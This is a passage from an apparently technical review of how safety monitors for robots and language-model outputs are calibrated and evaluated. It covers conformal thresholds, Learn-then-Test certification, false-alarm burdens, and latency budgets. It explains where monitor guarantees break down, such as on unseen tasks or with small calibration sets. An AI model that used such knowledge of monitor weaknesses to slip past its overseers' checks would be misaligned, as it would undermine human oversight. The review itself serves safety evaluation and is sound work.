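A 10% target means that at most 10% of successful runs should trigger an alarm at any point in the run, which is stricter than a 10% rate per step. The target doesn't limit how many failures the checker misses, because the calibration uses no failed runs. *SAFE* describes an alarm as declaring a failure "with nominal confidence 1 − α", where α is the target rate, but 1 − α is not the share of alarms that are correct.

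The guarantee holds only if the calibration runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. New objects, different lighting or an updated VLA can break this assumption. *SAFE*'s main test also breaks it by calibrating the band on tasks that the detector trained on and then applying it to unseen ones. That is a sensible way to test how well the method transfers, but the guaranteed false-positive rate doesn't apply.

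When Podolinsky and colleagues calibrated VLA-TuG with the single-number method and a 20% target, it stopped 19% of successful runs on familiar tasks but 37% on unseen ones. With a 30% target, it stopped 29% and 57%. A checker calibrated in the laboratory could therefore stop nearly twice as many successful runs as intended when the robot is given new tasks.

### How far a small calibration set can miss the target

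Even with exchangeable runs, the 9.8% in the example is an average over all the sets of 50 runs that the team might have recorded, and the team has only one set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low, and the checker will raise too many false alarms for as long as the team uses that threshold.

The true false-positive rate of a threshold set in this way follows a Beta distribution, here Beta(5, 46), whatever the distribution of the scores. The rate exceeds 10% when the threshold falls below the score that exactly 10% of all successful runs would exceed. This happens if no more than four of the 50 calibration runs exceed that score, which has a probability of 43%.

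| Successful runs used | Average false-positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 10% | Rate exceeded in 1 calibration out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 39% | 22% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 43% | 17% |
| 500 | 10.0% | 48% | 12% |

These figures are calculated for the single-number method with a 10% target. More runs bring the true rate closer to 10%, but they don't make it more likely to stay below 10%, because the method sets the threshold to give a rate of 10%, with no margin. A time-varying band also reduces each run to one number, its largest deviation, so it has much the same limitation.

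### Paying for confidence with a stricter threshold

Two different guarantees are possible for an alarm threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, compare them for CRC (conformal risk control) Monitor, which watches a language model's output and stops it when a safety score falls below a threshold. The same logic applies when a high score means danger. They tested the monitor on mathematical solutions and harmful conversations, not on robots.

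The basic version promises the target on average. It picks the most sensitive threshold for which

(false alarms in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

*A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a news article about the system, describes the correction as a small padding that makes the threshold more conservative. The padding is small enough that, with 50 safe outputs and a 10% target, the threshold still allows four false alarms, because 5/51 is below 10% and 6/51 is not. This is the same threshold as in the conformal example, so its true false-positive rate also exceeds 10% in 43% of calibrations.

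The stricter version guarantees, with a stated confidence such as 95%, that the false-positive rate will stay within the target. It calculates an upper confidence limit for the rate at each threshold and accepts only thresholds whose limit is below the target. With exact binomial probabilities, 50 calibration runs and a 10% target, this allows at most one false alarm. The true rate would then average 3.9% and exceed 10% in only about 3% of calibrations. Schirmer and colleagues use a different bound, but in their tests, too, the stricter version detected fewer wrong solutions than the basic one.

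This guarantee also requires more data. The calculation is the same as for a test with no misses. At 95% confidence, a 1% false-alarm target requires at least 299 successful runs with no alarm, and a 10% target requires at least 29. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that statisticians had calculated such minimum sample sizes for classifiers before anyone monitored language models.

Neither version guarantees a high detection rate. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, CRC Monitor with a 20% false-alarm target caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs in one set of conversations but only 32% in another. The main difference was the scoring model. The first set used one trained to spot harm word by word, while the second used a general-purpose safety model. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced a dedicated scoring model with the language model's own word probabilities, detection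 of wrong mathematical solutions fell from over 90% to about 50% at a false-alarm target of roughly 30%.

Calibrating the threshold on unsafe outputs instead limits the miss rate. The false-alarm rate then has no limit, and in the reported tests it was high whenever the permitted miss rate was low. For a robot that works near people, a limit on misses is arguably the more valuable guarantee, but an operator would want both limits.

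### Promising both rates with Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test can certify several targets at once. It tests each possible threshold and returns only those that pass, which may be none. Podolinsky and colleagues use it to set a maximum false-positive rate and a minimum early detection rate for VLA-TuG.

For each of 181 thresholds, they calculate two probabilities from the calibration runs. The first is the chance of seeing so few false alarms if the true false-positive rate were exactly at its target. The second is the chance of seeing so few missed or late detections if the true early detection rate were exactly at its target. A threshold passes only if both probabilities are small.

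Testing 181 thresholds separately would let some pass by luck. The procedure therefore starts at 40 points along the scale and tests neighbouring thresholds in turn from each point until one fails. The total permitted risk of wrongly certifying a threshold is 10%, split equally so that each of the 40 sequences of tests gets 0.25%. Among the thresholds that pass, the researchers choose the one with the highest early detection rate on the calibration runs.

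VLA-TuG's training is also designed for early alarms. *SAFE* labels every step of a failed run as a failure, including those after the robot has dropped the object. VLA-TuG trains only on the steps up to the failure, on the theory that training on later steps would make it recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. On LIBERO-X, the larger simulated benchmark, the alternative labelling schemes reduced its early-detection area by 24% to 50% on average.

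Measuring early detection requires knowing when each failure happened. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled the failure times from video in a dataset of 3,180 simulated episodes, at about one cent per failed episode, so early detection rates depend on the model's labels. When the researchers moved every failure time one or two seconds later, the ranking of the checkers on LIBERO-X stayed the same. On the physical robot, SAFE overtook VLA-TuG after a one-second shift.

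The calibration test repeated the whole procedure 14 times on LIBERO-X, each time with separate training and calibration data. For each false-positive target, the researchers reported the highest early-detection target that could be certified in at least half of the runs. The table compares these results with those of the single-number conformal method, which sets no detection target.

| False-positive target | Early-detection target | Runs certified | Certified runs meeting the false-positive / early-detection target, unseen tasks | Single-number method: runs meeting the false-positive target, seen / unseen tasks |
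|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0 of 14 | – | 57% / 50% |
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 86% / 71% | 57% / 14% |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 71% / 57% | 57% / 21% |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 75% / 75% | 57% / 7% |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 86% / 57% | 57% / 0% |
| 40% | 55% | 10 of 14 | 60% / 80% | 64% / 0% |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 40% / 90% | 71% / 0% |

On seen tasks, every certified run met both targets. With targets of 15% and above, Learn-then-Test returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs. The time-varying band that *SAFE* uses always returned a threshold, but it met the false-positive target in only 50% to 79% of runs on seen tasks and 0% to 36% on unseen tasks.

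The certified targets are modest. A checker certified for a false-positive rate of at most 20% and a detection rate of at least 35% may stop one successful run in five and still miss, or catch too late, almost two thirds of the failures. Actual performance on seen tasks was better, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of 58%. If the base rate of failures is known, the two targets also imply a minimum precision.

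The single-number method largely met its guarantee on seen tasks, although Podolinsky and colleagues argue that the simpler methods can give a false sense of safety. The guarantee covers only the average false-positive rate, which was 9.3% for the 10% target and 19.2% for the 20% target. With the 66 to 90 successful runs in these calibration sets, the Beta distribution implies that the true rate should meet a 10% target in about 54% to 69% of calibrations. The observed 57% falls within that range.

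Much of Learn-then-Test's advantage comes from choosing a stricter threshold. Compare its results for a 20% target with those of the single-number method for a 10% target:

| | False-positive / early detection rate, seen tasks | False-positive / early detection rate, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% target | 10.4% / 58.1% | 15.5% / 37.0% |
| Single-number method, 10% target | 9.3% / 53.4% | 15.6% / 35.3% |

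The checkers behave almost identically. The comparison is imperfect because the first row averages only the seven certified runs, which may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that a team using the simple method could get similar protection on new tasks by setting its target false-alarm rate well below what it can tolerate. Learn-then-Test adds a principled way to choose how far below and a limit on missed failures.

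The researchers take a failure to certify as a sign that the model cannot support the requested rates, but the calibration set may instead be too small to prove that it can. With 66 to 90 successful runs, a threshold passes the 10% test only if at most one of them triggers an alarm. The single-number method would allow five to eight. With 500 successful runs, Learn-then-Test could accept a threshold at which about 6% of them triggered an alarm. On the physical robot, the team did not attempt certification because each calibration set had only 12 to 14 successes.

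Podolinsky and colleagues caution that the shares on unseen tasks are "trends over 14 runs, not precise rates". The 86% for the 15% target, for instance, is six certified runs out of seven. Six of the 14 runs also share two sets of unseen tasks, so the 14 runs are not fully independent evidence. The guarantee doesn't cover unseen tasks, because calibration and test runs are no longer exchangeable there. The results on these tasks are encouraging, but a robot with different new tasks could do worse.

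### Why tuning on the test cases flatters a checker

All these guarantees assume that the team sets the threshold on different runs from the ones it uses to report results. If a team tries many thresholds on the test cases and reports the best result, that result is partly due to chance.

A checker that outputs random numbers has a true balanced accuracy of 50% at any threshold. If an evaluator tests it on 20 safe and 20 unsafe cases and picks the threshold that works best on those 40, the reported balanced accuracy will average 58.7%. With 200 cases of each kind, it will average 53.0%. Using test results to choose any other setting, such as the prompt wording or the model, also inflates the reported accuracy.

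*RoboSafe* chose one of its weights in this way. When the guardrail looks up past examples that resemble the current situation, the weight sets how much similarity of action counts relative to similarity of surroundings. The researchers tried nine values, from 0.1 to 0.9, on one of their three agents, ProgPrompt, using the safe and unsafe instruction sets. They picked 0.6, where success on safe tasks peaked at 90.3% and the rate of refusals for the correct reason, 92.3%, was close to its maximum. The paper reports the same two figures as its main results for ProgPrompt. The researchers chose the guardrail's language model from a similar comparison. The eight examples initially in the guardrail's memory did come from a separate training portion of the benchmark.

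Tuning probably raised RoboSafe's scores only slightly. The published percentages are consistent with 300 instructions in each set. With that many instructions, if all nine weights had a true success rate of 90% and their results varied independently, the best would score about 2.6 points too high on average. The real gain should be smaller, because the nine weights were tested on the same instructions and would tend to fail on the same ones. Tuning therefore cannot explain RoboSafe's lead of nearly 70 points over ThinkSafe on safe tasks with ProgPrompt, but it matters more for close comparisons. On safe tasks, RoboSafe beat the rule-based AgentSpec by 2.3 points with ProgPrompt, the agent used for tuning, but lost to it by 4 and 5 points with the other two agents. The agents also differ in other ways, so this pattern doesn't prove that tuning made the difference.

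Researchers can also choose the false-positive target by looking at the results. In *Foresight*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of band as *SAFE* for a checker that predicts the consequences of a robot's actions. They try a range of targets and report the one with the best balanced accuracy in cross-validation, so the reported accuracy isn't necessarily what a target fixed in advance would have achieved. They choose targets for the competing checkers in the same way, which makes the comparison fairer, and also report the area under the ROC curve because it doesn't depend on this choice. On their longest tasks, their checker led the best competitor by 14 points in balanced accuracy but by only 4 points in area under the curve.

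A poorly chosen threshold for the baseline can affect a comparison between methods. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026), a paper on sorting computer security alerts, withdraws an earlier reported advantage of 25.7% for conformal risk control because the baseline's threshold had been chosen using the true labels of held-out cases. Against a correctly calibrated threshold, the conformal method had no advantage in that test.

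The remedy is to divide the data before looking at any results. Podolinsky and colleagues use 65% of the episodes from familiar tasks for training, 15% for choosing between model versions, 10% for calibration and 10% for the final test, and they keep the unseen tasks separate. *SAFE* also keeps its unseen tasks separate, but it uses the same runs from familiar tasks to tune the detector, calibrate the band and report results for those tasks. Its results on unseen tasks are therefore more trustworthy than those on familiar ones. Dividing the data leaves fewer runs for each purpose, which left VLA-TuG with calibration sets too small to certify a 10% false-positive rate.

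## What the rates mean over a working day

Detection rates and false-positive rates describe single verdicts. Someone who runs a robot all day also wants to know how many alarms are real and how often the robot will stop unnecessarily. The answers depend on how often the robot proposes something unsafe and how many checks it goes through per hour, both of which are chosen by the designers in a benchmark.

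### Precision when hazards are rare

Let d be the detection rate, f the false-positive rate and b the base rate. Out of N cases, b × N are unsafe and the checker stops a share d of them. The other (1 − b) × N are safe, and it wrongly stops a share f of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

SafeGate stopped all 100 unsafe commands and 6 of the 83 safe ones, so d is 100% and f is 7.2%. The table applies the formula to all five checkers in that test. The first column gives the precision that *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* reports. The other two columns are calculated here, assuming that d and f stay the same when unsafe commands become rarer.

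| Checker | 55% unsafe (the test) | 1% unsafe | 0.1% unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 94.3% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
| SELP | 86.0% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| RoboGuard | 74.4% | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.8% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The SafeGate paper also reports 0.06 false stops for every correct one. If 1% of commands were unsafe, there would be about seven false stops for every correct one, and if 0.1% were unsafe, there would be about 72.

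These figures are rough. The 95% interval for SafeGate's false-positive rate runs from 3.4% to 14.9%, so its precision at a 1% base rate could be from about 6% to 23%. The base rates of 1% and 0.1% are illustrative. A household's harmless commands may also be easier to judge than the benchmark's.

If a checker detects nearly every unsafe command, about half its alarms are correct when its false-positive rate equals the share of commands that are unsafe. So if one command in 1,000 is unsafe, the checker can wrongly stop only about one safe command in 1,000 if half its alarms are to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is that low would take 2,995 safe commands with no false stops, 36 times as many as the SafeGate benchmark contains.

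### The precision that VLA-TuG guarantees

Podolinsky and colleagues use the same formula to calculate a guaranteed minimum precision for VLA-TuG, their failure monitor. They insert the highest false-positive rate and the lowest early detection rate that their calibration permits. The resulting minimum is between 58.1% and 70.7%, depending on the targets.

The bound also depends on the share of runs that fail, which the researchers take from the calibration set. When both targets are 15%, they cancel out and the bound equals that share. The bound for those targets is 58.1%, so about 58% of the calibration runs must have failed. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 15% of runs would therefore satisfy this guarantee. VLA-TuG did far better, with an observed precision of 92.5% on familiar tasks.

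A test of failure detection needs many failures, but few people would put a robot to work if it failed more than half the time. If the robot fails in only 5% of runs, the precision guaranteed by a false-positive target of 20% and an early-detection target of 35% falls from 70.7% at the test's failure rate to 8.4%. At those targets, VLA-TuG achieved a false-positive rate of 10.4% and an early-detection rate of 58.1% on familiar tasks. With a 5% failure rate, that would give a precision of about 23%, or somewhat higher if late alarms also count.

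On unseen tasks, the bound held in every certified run for false-positive targets up to 30%, but in only eight of ten runs at 40% and seven of ten at 50%. Podolinsky and colleagues attribute this to changes in the share of failures, and write that using the unseen tasks' own share removes most of the misses. This worked at the 40% target, where the bound then held in all ten runs, but at 50% it held in six instead of seven. A changed failure share can't fully explain the misses at 50%, because the false-positive rate itself exceeded its target in six of the ten runs.

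They suggest using a moving average to track the share of runs that fail during operation. This is difficult because once an alarm stops a run, nobody learns whether the run would have failed. An operator could let a random sample of flagged runs continue, but only where a failure would be harmless.

### From one check to a whole task

VLA-TuG computes a new score each time the VLA produces a chunk of motion, which is every 400 milliseconds on the larger simulated benchmark. A 60-second task therefore involves 150 checks. As in the example of 20-step episodes, the chance of at least one false stop in n independent checks is

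1 − (1 − f)^n

With a false-positive rate of f = 0.1% per check, about 14% of harmless tasks end in a false stop. At f = 1%, 78% do. Keeping false stops to 5% of tasks would require a false-positive rate of about one in 2,900 checks. On the physical robot in the same study, a chunk lasts 120 milliseconds, so there are 500 checks a minute, and f = 0.1% would stop 39% of harmless one-minute tasks.

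Successive checks are not independent, though. A camera image changes little in 400 milliseconds, and VLA-TuG's network also retains information from earlier steps, so false alarms probably come in bursts. If a burst lasts L checks on average, the number of separate bursts is the number of false alarms divided by L. The chance of a false stop is then approximately 1 − e^(−n × f / L).

| False-positive rate per check | Independent checks | Bursts of ten checks | Same verdict throughout a task |
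|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% of tasks | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 78% of tasks | 14% | 1% |

Checking more often adds fewer false stops than it would if false positives were independent. If the robot checks the same scene three times as often, each burst of false positives contains about three times as many checks, but the number of bursts per minute stays about the same. An evaluator can measure the bursts by replaying recorded successful runs through the checker without letting it stop them.

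Correlation also affects who gets the false stops. Suppose a checker wrongly stops the robot whenever a task involves one particular glass bowl. Most of the user's tasks run without interruption, but every task with that bowl fails, and repeating the command doesn't help.

A rate per check and a rate per episode are therefore not comparable. VLA-TuG's false-positive rate is per episode, so it already includes the accumulation of false alarms across checks. For an episode of 150 checks, a rate of 10% per episode could correspond to 0.07% per check if the checks are independent, or to 10% if they all give the same result. A checker with a published rate of 1% per check could easily interrupt more work than one with a rate of 10% per episode.

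Rates per episode also depend on episode length. If false alarms occur at a steady rate and spoil 10% of one-minute tasks, they will spoil about 41% of five-minute tasks (1 − 0.9^5).

### False stops per hour

Multiplying the false-positive rate by the number of safe cases per hour gives the expected number of false alarms per hour, which an operator can use directly. The workloads in this table are assumptions. The calculation treats every case as safe and ignores the time each stop takes.

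| Checker | Assumed work per hour | False stops per hour | Per eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate, 7.2% of safe commands | 10 commands | 0.7 | 6 |
| VLA-TuG, 10.4% of successful runs (familiar tasks) | 60 one-minute tasks | 6 | 50 |
| VLA-TuG, 15.5% of successful runs (unseen tasks) | 60 one-minute tasks | 9 | 74 |
| Invented checker, 0.1% of checks, independent | 9,000 checks | 9 | 72 |
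| Invented checker, 0.1% of checks, bursts of ten | 9,000 checks | 0.9 | 7 |

SafeGate would interrupt far less often than VLA-TuG because it judges only one command at a time, even though its false-positive rate is not much lower. A false stop from SafeGate also comes before the robot moves, whereas one from VLA-TuG may leave the robot holding something.

*Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022) cites a five-year deployment of three museum robots by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, in which the mean time between failures was about 72 to 216 hours. A monitor that raised six false alarms an hour on such a robot would produce at least 430 false alarms for every real failure. Robots that handle objects will fail more often, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that an alarm is less likely to be real when the robot is more reliable.

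### How people respond to frequent false alarms

According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of alarm systems often set thresholds very low, deliberately accepting many false alarms to miss as few critical events as possible. Operators who experience frequent false alarms can lose trust and respond more slowly and less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If an operator habitually approves one in five correctly flagged commands, a checker that detects every unsafe command prevents only 80% of them.

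The size of the effect is uncertain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants in its experiments ignored driver warnings whether or not the warnings were mostly reliable. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates, and one in which false alarms helped, because drivers who ignored the system were affected less when it missed a hazard.

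*A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) recorded how trust changed within ten seconds of a false alarm. Trust fell after 38 false alarms (25.2%) and rose after 28 (18.5%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Missing alarms had a worse effect on trust than alarms that sounded. But the change in trust within ten seconds of a single alarm is a poor guide to how someone behaves after weeks of alarms.

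Less evidence comes from people who supervise robots. In the simulation described in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, participants managed four ground robots with help from a software agent. The experimenters set the agent's reliability at 60% or 90% and made its errors either mainly false alarms or mainly misses. The type of error affected participants' performance on tasks that involved visual scanning, such as detecting targets. A single accuracy figure for a checker is therefore not enough to predict its effect on an operator. However, the agent recommended changes of plan, and an operator might react differently to a checker that halts the robot.

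People can also switch a safeguard off. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from the German social accident insurance body DGUV, reports a survey of 839 people, most of them occupational safety specialists. Respondents estimated that workers bypass the safeguards on 27.2% of machines (10% permanently and about 17% temporarily), usually because the safeguard slows or prevents a task. About 45% said that workers frequently or permanently bypass movable guards, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less. These are estimates from volunteers and concern machinery in general, not false alarms. Still, a checker that needlessly interrupts work 50 times a day gives its users a similar reason to bypass it.

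Designers can reduce this burden without making the checker more accurate. A common method is to show an alarm only if it persists, but *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* (2018) warns that this may suppress real alarms that occur only once. It proposes instead that the system learn from the alarms the operator dismisses. That seems risky for a safety checker, since an operator who has stopped checking alarms carefully would teach it to suppress real ones too.

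Another option is to report each condition only once. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged home robot that starts a 60-second safety check if an older person appears to be lying down or has their eyes closed. Once the person replies "okay", the robot ignores that condition until it ends, so a long rest causes only one interruption. But someone who is asleep may not answer, and the robot then declares an emergency.

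A high false-positive rate is easier to tolerate if alarms don't stop the robot. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) describes search robots in an underground competition. Finding enough objects in unfamiliar surroundings meant accepting many false alarms, and an operator reviewed every detection before submitting it. Software on the robots tracked each detected object's location, which greatly reduced the number of reports without raising the detection threshold. Operator review works for a search because a report can wait for a minute, but it is too slow for a checker that has to prevent the next movement.

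### Hazards too rare to observe

False stops are frequent enough to count, but serious injuries should be so rare that a test never includes one. If harmful events occur at a constant average rate of r per hour and independently of each other, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−r × T). Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% limit, the rule of three in units of time:

r ≈ 3 / T

If a robot works for 1,000 hours without harming anyone, we can conclude only that it causes harm less than about once in 333 hours.

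Machinery standards are much stricter. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, defines five performance levels by the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The last two columns show how long a test would have to run without such a failure to demonstrate each level.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots at 2,000 hours a year |
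|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 weeks |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1.5 years |
| c | 3 in 1 million | 1 million | 5 years |
| d | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 15 years |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 150 years |

Strictly speaking, updating the robot's model would restart the count, and developers are unlikely to leave a model unchanged for 15 years. Testing also puts people at risk. Sinha and colleagues point out that evaluating safety in the real world is slow, costly and, by definition, unsafe.

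The comparison with ISO 13849-1 is also imperfect. The standard's figures describe how often a safety function stops working, for instance because a relay sticks, and engineers calculate them from component data and the circuit design. A language-model judge can miss a hazard even when its hardware is working. To prevent injuries, an operator needs both hardware failures and missed hazards to be rare, but the standard's calculation covers only hardware failures.

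An evaluator can get further by splitting the rate into two parts:

missed unsafe actions per hour = unsafe actions proposed per hour × miss rate

Suppose a household robot receives one unsafe command every 100 hours. SafeGate missed none of 100 unsafe cases, so its miss rate could be as high as 3.0%, and up to three unsafe commands could get through every 10,000 hours. That is three times the limit for level a, the least demanding level. Meeting the limit for level d would require a miss rate of at most one in 10,000, and showing that would take 30,000 unsafe cases without a miss. This is far more practical than three million hours of operation, but it is still 67 times the number of hazardous tasks in SafeAgentBench. The cases would also have to be independent and resemble what people ask for. Not every missed command ends in an injury, so the rate of harm should be lower than the rate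 of missed commands.

### Evidence that does not require millions of hours

Engineers can prove that software follows a simple rule instead of testing it. For example, if a robot must stop whenever its scanner detects someone within two metres, they can prove that the software always issues the stop command. The proof assumes that the scanner detects the person, that the brakes work and that two metres is enough room to stop. Engineers can use component data to estimate how often the hardware fails, and they can measure the stopping distance.

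This approach is much harder to apply to the open-ended hazards that language-model judges are meant to catch. Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, argue that a goal such as "do not harm humans" is often too ambiguous to formalise, while pixels and neural activations have no clear meaning for a rule to refer to. They propose describing the scene as objects and relations, then proving what each part of the system does under stated assumptions about the others. The proofs apply only when those assumptions hold. If the perception software labels a crawling child as a toy, a correctly proved rule about people won't protect the child.

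Accelerated simulation replaces hours on real robots with computing time. A thousand simulated robots running day and night would accumulate three million hours in 125 days. Evaluators can save more time by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur, then weighting each result by how often the situation occurs in reality. If a child runs in front of the robot once in 1,000 real hours and the robot hits the child in one of 10,000 simulated encounters, the estimated rate is one collision in ten million hours. An error in the assumed frequency causes a proportional error in the estimate, so if children run in front of the robot ten times as often as assumed, the true collision rate is ten times as high as estimated.

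The simulated encounters also have to be realistic. Zheng and colleagues warn that language models can generate scenarios with implausible arrangements of objects or physically impossible conditions, which they would filter out using explicit rules about the scene. Sinha and colleagues call for statistical methods that combine many imperfect simulated tests with a few real ones. Evaluators would run some cases both in simulation and on a real robot, then use the comparison to adjust the remaining simulated results, much as they would correct a judging model's labels. But they can run only relatively harmless cases on a real robot, so they have to assume that the simulator is at least as accurate for dangerous ones.

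Staged deployment collects evidence from real use while limiting the harm. A company might start with ten slow robots that carry only light objects under supervision, then allow more robots, higher speeds and hotter or heavier loads. If ten robots work 2,000 hours each without harming anyone, the upper limit on the rate is 3 / 20,000, or 1.5 harmful events per 10,000 hours. At that limit, 100 robots working the same hours the next year could cause up to 30 harmful events. Any tenfold expansion over an equal period gives the same figure, however long the first stage lasted.

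A clean record in one stage of deployment is weak evidence that a much larger stage will be harmless, so the company has to keep the worst possible injury minor until it has far more hours of operation. The record is also of little use for predicting the next stage if that stage introduces new homes, tasks or model versions. Events that supervisors prevent don't appear in the record as harm, so the company should count each intervention and replay it in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it.

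## How the time available limits the checker

A correct alarm prevents harm only if the robot can still react to it. Most of the detection rates discussed so far count an alarm no matter when it comes. Even the early detection rate counts an alarm that coincides with the failure, when there is no time left to stop. How fast a checker must be depends on the hazard, the robot's brakes and the other software between the camera and the motors.

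### The latency budget

Suppose a person walks towards a moving robot arm. The first sign of the hazard is the person coming into a sensor's view, and the harm is the arm hitting them. In between, the sensor has to capture and process its data, the checker has to reach a verdict, the stop command has to travel to the motors, and the arm has to come to rest:

sensing + checking + communication + stopping ≤ time from the first sign to the harm

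The latency budget is the longest that the check may take. It equals the time available before contact minus the time needed for sensing, communication and stopping the robot. If contact is 750 ms away, sensing and communication take 50 ms each, and the arm needs 400 ms to stop, the budget is 250 ms.

ISO 13855, the international standard for positioning safeguards such as light curtains, applies the same reasoning to distances. Its current edition, from 2024, calculates the separation distance between the safeguard and the hazard as

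S = K × T + D_DS + Z

K is the person's approach speed, and T is the overall response time, from detection until the dangerous movement has ended. D_DS is how far someone can reach towards the hazard before the safeguard detects them, and Z covers extra allowances, such as for measurement errors. K is usually 1.6 m/s for a walking person, who therefore covers 0.08 m during a 50 ms check and 0.80 m during a 500 ms check.

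The table assumes that sensing, communication and stopping take 500 ms together, as in the example, and that D_DS and Z add up to one metre.

| Time for the check | Distance walked during the check | Separation distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.08 m | 1.88 m |
| 250 ms | 0.40 m | 2.20 m |
| 500 ms | 0.80 m | 2.60 m |
| 3 s | 4.80 m | 6.60 m |

Few kitchens have 6.6 metres of free space. If the robot moves towards the person, the distance must include the robot's travel too. The formula also assumes that the safeguard reliably detects the person. Engineers can establish this for a light curtain but not for a language-model judge, so for such a judge the formula gives only the distance needed when the judge correctly raises an alarm.

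A checker that runs at intervals adds waiting time. The failure monitor VLA-TuG, for example, produces a score only every 400 ms in the larger simulated benchmark. Podolinsky and colleagues measured 54 ms for the VLA's computation and 0.12 ms for VLA-TuG's. If a person appears just after the VLA has taken in its camera images, about 454 ms can pass before a score reflects their presence, and by then the person has walked 0.73 m. Making VLA-TuG twice as fast would save a tenth of a millimetre of that, while checking twice as often would save up to 32 cm. (VLA-TuG predicts failed tasks, not collisions, so this example concerns only its timing.)

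The deadline can also come before the harm. A cup that slips from a gripper 0.8 m above the floor takes 0.4 seconds to land, but stopping the arm during the fall would not save it. The evaluator should therefore set the deadline at the last moment when the robot's planned reaction would still prevent the harm.

### Counting only the alarms that leave time to stop

The timely detection rate is the share of all unsafe cases in which the alarm comes early enough for the robot to finish reacting before the deadline. It equals the ordinary detection rate multiplied by the share of detected cases that leave the robot enough time to react.

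Suppose a checker recognises 90% of unsafe cases, and the time between the first sign of danger and the deadline is spread evenly between zero and two seconds. If the check takes 50 ms and sensing, communication and stopping take another 500 ms, the robot needs at least 550 ms, which is available in 72.5% of cases. The timely detection rate is therefore 0.90 × 72.5%, or about 65%.

| Time for the check | Time needed in total | Detection rate | Timely detection rate |
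|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 0.55 s | 90% | 65% |
| 200 ms | 0.70 s | 90% | 59% |
| 500 ms | 1.00 s | 90% | 45% |
| 1 s | 1.50 s | 90% | 23% |
| 1.5 s or more | 2.00 s or more | 90% | 0% |

In this example, each additional 100 ms of checking time lowers the timely detection rate by 4.5 percentage points. A more accurate checker that detects 98% of unsafe cases but takes 500 ms would have a timely detection rate of 49%, below the faster checker's 65%. An evaluation that reported only the ordinary detection rate would wrongly rank the slower checker higher.

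To calculate the timely detection rate for a real robot, an evaluator needs the alarm time and deadline for each unsafe case, and the robot's stopping time at that speed and load. Published evaluations measure something simpler. In the early detection rate for VLA-TuG, the failure time is the earliest moment at which the responsible mistake becomes apparent or, if no single mistake stands out, the moment when a human operator would take over. If a robot grips a cup badly and drops it five seconds later, an alarm after the failure time could still prevent the breakage, but if the robot knocks the cup over, an alarm at the failure time is useless. The early detection rate can therefore be higher or lower than the timely detection rate.

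In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) compared alarms with failure times marked by hand. They recorded 500 runs of each of three VLAs on ten long simulated tasks, then went through the runs frame by frame to mark when the robot first clearly deviated from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. If the robot recovered and completed the task, they also marked the recovery. An alarm during such a temporary deviation is correct according to these labels, but it would be a false positive in an evaluation based only on whether the run succeeded.

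Ma and colleagues then tried 15 alarm thresholds for each detector. For each threshold, they plotted balanced accuracy over individual time steps against the average alarm time in failed runs, as a fraction of the run's length. At the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, FailureSpot's average alarm came before the average true start of failure. They conclude that this allows timely intervention.

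However, the average alarm time can be early even when some alarms are late. Suppose four runs all start to fail at their halfway point, and the alarms come after 10%, 20%, 70% and 80% of the run. The average is 45%, but two of the four alarms are late. Fractions of a run also don't show how many seconds the robot has to react. An alarm that comes 5% of the run before the failure starts gives the robot half a second in a ten-second run and three seconds in a one-minute run. FailureSpot's result therefore shows that its alarms tend to be early, but not what share of them would leave time to stop.

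Another measure avoids marking when each failure starts, which is laborious and somewhat arbitrary if a robot may retry a failed step. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) define the penalised detection time as the fraction of a failed run that has passed when the alarm comes, or 1 if no alarm comes. The penalty prevents a detector from looking fast by reporting only the easy failures. They average this time at each threshold, plot the averages against precision and report the area under the curve. A low area means that alarms are early and precise.

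Scoring detectors by penalised detection time can reverse their ranking. On a set of simulated tasks with a VLA called X-VLA, the detector STAC ranked failed and successful runs almost perfectly. Its area under the precision-recall curve was 1.00, compared with 0.94 for Seligmann and colleagues' detector, VLA-FAIL. But STAC raised its alarms later, and its penalised detection time was worse, at 0.31 compared with 0.18 for VLA-FAIL.

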